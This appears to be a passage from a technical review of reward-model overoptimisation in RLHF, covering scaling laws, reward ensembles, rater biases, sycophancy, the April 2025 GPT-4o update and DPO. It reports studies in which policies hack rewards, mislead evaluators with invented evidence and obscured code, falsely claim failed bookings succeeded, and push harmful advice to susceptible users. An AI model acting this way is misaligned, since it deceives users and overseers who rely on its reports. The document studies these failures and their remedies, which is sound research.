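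Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger one did not exploit it faster. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

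The main PPO experiments used no KL penalty. Adding one made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, but did not raise its gold score at a given KL distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold score as stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

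### Why random errors only shrink the gain

Searching for high scores selects overrated responses even when a reward model's errors are random. Arithmetically, though, this effect can't explain the fall in the gold score.

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, where the two are independent and normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected gold score is

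average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold score. If the noise has three times that variance, the response is 1 point above average. The fraction shrinks as noise grows but never reaches zero, so in this model selecting harder on the proxy always raises the gold score on average, though by less than it raises the proxy score.

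Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to keep rewarding extra length even after answers have become too long. Its errors are then no longer independent of the responses, because the ones it overrates most are all too long. In related experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They didn't directly test whether such errors caused the falls they measured.

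### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument about noise also assumed that errors follow a normal distribution. This distribution has *light tails*, meaning that the chance of a value above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, so huge errors are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of share returns, this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and a single extreme value can dominate an average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a KL penalty can fail to preserve any of the benefit of training.

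The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous, mistaken reward. Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward but only 0.15 nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy. Rewards above 100,000 occur once in 10¹⁵ responses, and raising their frequency to one in 10,000 adds the same 10 points but only 0.0024 nats. By choosing ever more extreme responses, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. Its users would notice no improvement, since at least 9,999 of every 10,000 responses are the same as before.

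The trick fails when the tails are light. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), each of these two changes requires about 10 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is unbounded, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The theorem for heavy tails proves that such policies exist, but training might never find one. The team also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result for random strings. The team then searched for inputs that the larger model would greatly overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by more than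 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out heavy tails, but it found no sign of an imminent problem.

Light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced the falls that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with errors that raise their scores, so selecting harder no longer yields better responses. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models instead had heavier tails than the open ones. Dependence seems more likely, because later experiments consistently found that reward models overrate particular features such as length.

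### How much optimisation the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias addressed how developers should change a KL budget as they collect more comparisons. They proposed that the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons.

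They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock suitable. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its choices are average. A policy that uses the comparisons can improve on this average by at most

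σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof combines two separate limits, one from K and one from M. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by m takes m²/(2σ²) nats, and no other change raises the average by m with fewer, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and give no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

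Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can get within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when M and K are large. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among √(2M) responses and so rank them all. The policy can then choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This still works when the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Adding data increases the achievable gain very little. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the data can support a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise this by 14%, to 4.5. The useful KL budget rises from 7.6 to 9.9 nats, because any tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 extra nats, the natural logarithm of 10. Developers risk overoptimisation if they exceed this budget and lose some of the possible gain if they stay below it.

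To test the law, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on new prompts with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

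However, a curve based on plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy do not show which of the two is right. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were free of noise. With noisy labels the fits were looser, at about 95% to 96%, and for the smallest proxy plain ln M fitted very slightly better. The experiments varied only the data and took the dependence on K from theory and earlier work. Larger datasets also had more prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the measured benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

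In practice, the law is more useful for adjusting the budget K than for choosing it, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and PPO uses many more nats than best-of-n for the same gain. The law also describes a ceiling but not the decline past the peak. The ideal proxy in the theory assigns each response its expected reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy never makes responses worse on average. The decline occurs because real reward models fall short of this ideal.

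### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one model overrates may get a more accurate score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. The five differed only in the random initialisation of the scalar head and the order of the training examples.

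They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose five models score one response 3.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and all five score a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of the single score of 3.0. The second response ranks higher by the lowest score, 1.2 to 0.9, and by the penalised mean, 1.2 to 1.08 if the penalty is half the variance.

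Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, while the plain mean overoptimised when labels were noisy. Ensembles finished about 30% above the average single reward model with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A β of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the gold score. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Adding more than four or five models to an ensemble brought little further improvement.

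Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using one network with three output heads that each produce a score. This network reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. The paper also reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score under PPO with different models.

### Errors that every member shares

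The ensemble members in those experiments started from the same pretrained model, so they may have had much in common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial parameters and which texts the model saw. They then used human preference data to make five reward models from each language model.

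All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, yet they differed in which responses they scored highest. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. In summarisation with best-of-n, the summaries chosen by single reward models beat one from the unoptimised policy 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model used as judge also preferred the ensembles' choices, but it detected more reward hacking under PPO.

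Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Anthropic's 2022 comparison of two preference models may have understated the problem because both models were pretrained on the same data.

The paper describes five hacks that even its most diverse ensembles did not stop. Training for helpfulness made the policy answer in lists about half the time, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled both their length and their longest stretch of overlap with the source. People had shown a slight preference for longer summaries with more copying, and training exaggerated it far beyond anything in the data. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. In each case, every model in the ensemble gave these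 outputs high scores.

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from how much their members disagree, which works best near their training data. Further away, the members may all extrapolate in the same way and so agree even when they are wrong. In line with this, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with unbiased errors grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the policy converges instead to the one that the biased reward would produce.

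Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on the loss. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. They measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares.

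They also prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were one point better and the judges were accurate. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases, however many judges there are. To detect the error, developers need outside evidence, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem.

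In a small experiment with school mathematics problems, averaging the scores of five judges picked a correct answer about three percentage points more often than using a single judge, and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the five more elaborate ways of choosing or combining judges clearly beat the plain mean at finding correct answers. The model writing the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

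### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Ensembles work with a fixed set of comparisons. The alternative is to gather new ones and retrain the reward model between rounds, as Anthropic's researchers did. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this approach. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, and α and β stay the same each time, the final gold score becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

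In the earlier PPO example, where the score peaked at 1.8 at 20 nats, splitting the same distance into four rounds would raise the score to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they noted that it must fail when the number of rounds, k, is large. The prediction also assumes that each new reward model is as reliable from its starting point as the first was from the original one.

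In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below its starting point once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, provided that each round restarted the policy from the supervised model.

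Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this reward model had been trained on four times as many comparisons as the first, which would have helped even without fresh responses. But the fresh responses also helped, since reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, did much better than the first one.

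The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. A policy that continued from the end of the previous round kept any damage from overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This setup is the closest to the one in Gao and colleagues' formula, but the comparison is hardly fair because each round ran long enough to overoptimise. Restarting from the supervised model avoided the problem but discarded whatever the policy had learned. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters undid some of the damage, but not enough to fix the worst runs.

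Gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four, whatever the team tried. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores rather than just the averages, the mismatch grew again at high KL in every round, once the policy had moved beyond the responses in the data. The gold model that labelled the new comparisons was right by definition, whereas people may repeat their mistakes in every round.

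## Errors that come from the people who judge, 2022 onwards

People who label responses disagree with one another, but they also share some mistakes, which collecting more labels does not average out. The best-studied are favouring long answers, favouring answers that agree with the user, and being persuaded by wrong answers that are well argued.

### Disagreement between raters

InstructGPT's labellers agreed on only about 73% of pairs, and raters disagree even where there is a right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked students with Python experience whether programs were correct. One student's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement), but with the truth at only 0.49. The students must have missed many of the same bugs, because if their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have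 correlated with each other at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24.

Independent mistakes do less harm. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer response A to response B, but 16% of labels are slips that reverse the rater's real choice. Then 77% of the labels favour A, and the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry model fits falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A still scores higher, so the policy moves towards it, but less far.

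Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as heterogeneous as well as noisy, yet the usual reward model gives each response one score for everybody. Suppose 60% of raters want a brief answer to a question and 40% want a detailed one. The fitted reward for the brief answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, the same gap as if every rater chose the brief answer 60% of the time. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the best policy gives the brief one 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives the brief one 98% of the time, and the 40% of people who want a detailed answer almost never get one.

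### Length

A preference for longer answers is easy to measure by counting tokens. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, people chose the preferred answer. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more votes on StackExchange, a site for technical questions. In RLCD, a set of conversations, nobody chose between responses, because a language model wrote the preferred one under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful.

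To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. These averages would have risen if training had improved answers of every length, but would have stayed much the same if it had only made answers longer, moving them into higher-scoring bins.

| Preference set | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain due to length | Pairs in which the longer response won |
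|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 98% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 47% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 73% | 63.1% |

The 98% figure is somewhat unreliable, because few WebGPT answers were as short after training as before, leaving little to compare within each length bin. In a run with three times the KL penalty, length still explained 85%. Stack answers started close to the maximum length, so extending them offered less gain.

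The last column shows that the labels favoured longer responses only slightly. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, so most of the exaggeration arose during the reward model's training. Singhal and colleagues followed its predictions over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the predictions stayed close to even. The pairs it predicted with confidence were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and in nearly all its confident mistakes it scored the longer response higher when people had chosen the shorter. Length was apparently much easier to learn than whatever else people were responding to.

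The researchers then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated raters (language models standing in for people) preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated raters may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length reward did and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

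Some of this length is surely useful, since a longer answer can contain more information. Human judges are not the only source of the bias towards length, which was just as visible in RLCD, where no person had judged anything. Training with DPO also tends to make a policy's answers longer.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Perez and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their prompts, users introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question. The models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view, and larger models did so more often.

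*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of the poem "Song", but went along with a user who attributed it to Sylvia Plath.

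All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a preference model of 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

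A further experiment tested whether a preference model would score agreement with the user above a true answer. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They had a model write responses that endorsed the misconception, and picked the most convincing from 4,096 attempts. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the bias towards agreement, because a bare correction gives no detail and might have lost to almost any full answer. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions they still lost 45% of the time.

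Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction over the sycophantic response, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Five people judged each pair without internet access. Other users had stated the misconceptions, so the sycophantic responses did not flatter the crowdworkers personally. Their mistakes seem more likely to have happened because they often couldn't tell which response was true.

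Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. Under best-of-n sampling from a different model, the selected responses repeated the user's mistakes less often and were less influenced by suggested answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences are not its only source.

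### How a small bias becomes a large one

Later work suggests that the bias in the labels is even smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three collections of human choices, separating cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

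Much of the preference for agreement was also justified, because the user's claim was valid. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not generally prefer flattery. They also point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn to reward agreement itself, even when the claim is invalid.

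A bias of this size can still matter a great deal after optimisation. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this happens, assuming unlimited comparisons and a policy that exactly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty.

Only pairs in which one response endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it can raise the reward for agreement relative to correction. If raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in every such pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of agreement.

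Optimisation then multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The raters were nearly indifferent, but with a β of 0.1, the resulting reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. If the reference policy endorsed the false belief 30% of the time, the optimised policy endorses it 76% of the time, or 96% if β is 0.05.

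In general, the change in the rate of agreement is

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where A is 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference policy's responses. The formula has some less obvious consequences. A policy that seldom agrees with a false belief in the first place is partly protected, because there is little for optimisation to multiply. In the example, a starting rate of 1% would rise only to about 7%. On the other hand, the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, especially when β is small. A few agreeing responses with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

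The vote count also doesn't fully predict whether the average reward will favour agreement or correction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement wins about 54% of the votes. But the Bradley-Terry model uses log-odds, and on that scale the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the other nine combined, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction.

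To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and had a model write 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then used best-of-n sampling on fresh responses, a larger n produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less on the rest. This also helps to explain the mixed results for Claude 2, since the same reward model can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others.

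### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy can also exploit the limits of what people can check. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the policy had to choose between two answers to questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice. In the other, it had to write programs that passed a full set of tests.

They trained one question-answering policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests.

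Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
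|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setup, became less accurate. They weren't trying less hard, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF.

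The evaluators' comments suggest how they went wrong. Before RLHF, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterwards, they were consistent and cited plausible evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of its made-up statistics. Programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

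When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not PPO. The setting was harsh, though. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, and a reward that checks only two easy tests encourages a policy to write programs that pass only easy tests. The question-answering results are harder to dismiss because those rewards came from ordinary human judgements.

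Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on programs from the model trained with RLHF.

### Users' ratings as a reward

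Users who click a chatbot's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may have little time and a personal stake in the answer, whereas paid raters have instructions and no such stake. But users' ratings are free, and companies have a commercial interest in pleasing their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on such ratings, with language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the policy on the best- and worst-rated ones, using a method that needs only a rating of each response, not a comparison between two.

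The study used four settings in which a bad answer might earn a good rating. In one, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rated the model well for encouraging them to give in. The model had ordinary safety training and almost always behaved properly in this setting at first, but it learned to encourage users within a few rounds of training.

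Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It gave such advice only to them and advised everyone else sensibly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, presumably because the test questions did not resemble conversations with susceptible users.

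These users were simulated, and the background information for the susceptible ones hinted fairly openly that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users give fainter clues, but a company has far more conversations to learn from.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

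OpenAI admitted in a brief first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that training combined several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how memory was used and how fresh the data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

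A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings might be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 above. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall and training discourages it, but at a weight of 0.7 it scores 0.05 higher and training encourages it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish experiments that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the ratings remains uncertain.

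Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and how much people use the product. The new reward signal already measured something similar, so the trial could hardly reveal that the signal was wrong. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI put more trust in the user trial and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

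Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even if user trials look good, and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and wanted long-term satisfaction to count heavily in training. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that flatters them.

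### What helps

Clearer guidelines for raters are the easiest remedy if developers know what to put in them. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that biases such as sycophancy are often not covered by the criteria anyone would think to give labellers. Once developers know about a bias, an instruction does seem to help, at least for models. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation scored by the Claude 2 preference model with a request for truthful answers, best-of-n sampling produced less sycophantic responses. Raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement, which may be evidence that framing matters for people too, but the dataset's raters, prompts and responses all differed from those in the other collections.

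Developers could also stop people from rating answers to their own prompts. A rater who shares the misconception in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, and the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate raters would make policies less sycophantic, but they did not test this. However, Lambert points out that a live conversation can't easily continue if somebody else has to choose each reply.

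The evidence on whether more skilled raters would help is discouraging so far, because the evaluators whom RLHF misled were experienced readers and programmers. Giving the people who supply the training labels more time did not solve the problem either. The reward model behind the first row of the table above was trained on judgements made without a time limit, and the resulting policy still got far more wrong answers accepted. Several careful people working without a time limit can establish the right answer, which is how the creators of the question set obtained theirs, but doing this for every training label costs far too much.

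Another option is to give raters an AI assistant that points out flaws, writes tests or argues the opposite case. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported that judges did better after models had argued both sides. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. Williams and colleagues had language models screen out problematic conversations before each round of training. This worked somewhat better than their other remedy, but in some settings the policy learned subtler manipulation that the screen missed. AI judges also have biases.

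Changing the training data has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from each preference set until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the trained policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and simulated raters preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing.

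To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned models in 2023 on synthetic examples of disagreeing with users' incorrect statements. The models became less sycophantic on new prompts and did no worse on general benchmarks. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into each round of training on user ratings, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which would have made the problem harder to notice.

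Developers can also correct the reward and leave the labels unchanged. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from any response that endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible. In the example with a reward gap of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. Earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. But training needs an automatic detector of agreement, which is another learned evaluator, and a policy optimised against it may learn to endorse beliefs in ways it doesn't detect.

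### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should not have. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The team wrote 3,298 messages to elicit unwarranted agreement, using tactics such as flattery, hostility and appeals to authority. An AI grader, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, judged whether each reply had failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

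The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so training on human preferences evidently doesn't have to produce this kind of sycophancy. The average was 34.2% when the user sounded unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user sounded open to it. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so rates in everyday conversations are presumably lower.

Many assistants now keep a profile of each user and read it before answering. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The researchers suggest leaving out the user's profile when the user needs to hear a correction.

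## Training on preferences without a separate reward model: DPO, 2023

RLHF with PPO fits a reward model to preference pairs, then optimises the policy against that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged these two steps into one. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, with a loss almost identical to a reward model's, and in theory it reaches the same policy as RLHF with PPO. Biased pairs can bias the policy under any training method that fits them.

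### What PPO costs

PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. The policy and the value network are trained, so they need additional memory for their updates. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several later algorithms designed to work without the value network.

PPO also has to sample new responses throughout training. Writing a response takes one pass through the network for every token, whereas a single pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) attribute most of RLHF's slowness to sampling. They add that RLHF is often unstable, especially when training runs across many machines. Developers must also choose many settings, including β, the clipping range, λ, the learning rates and the number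 of passes over each batch, and a poor choice can ruin a run.

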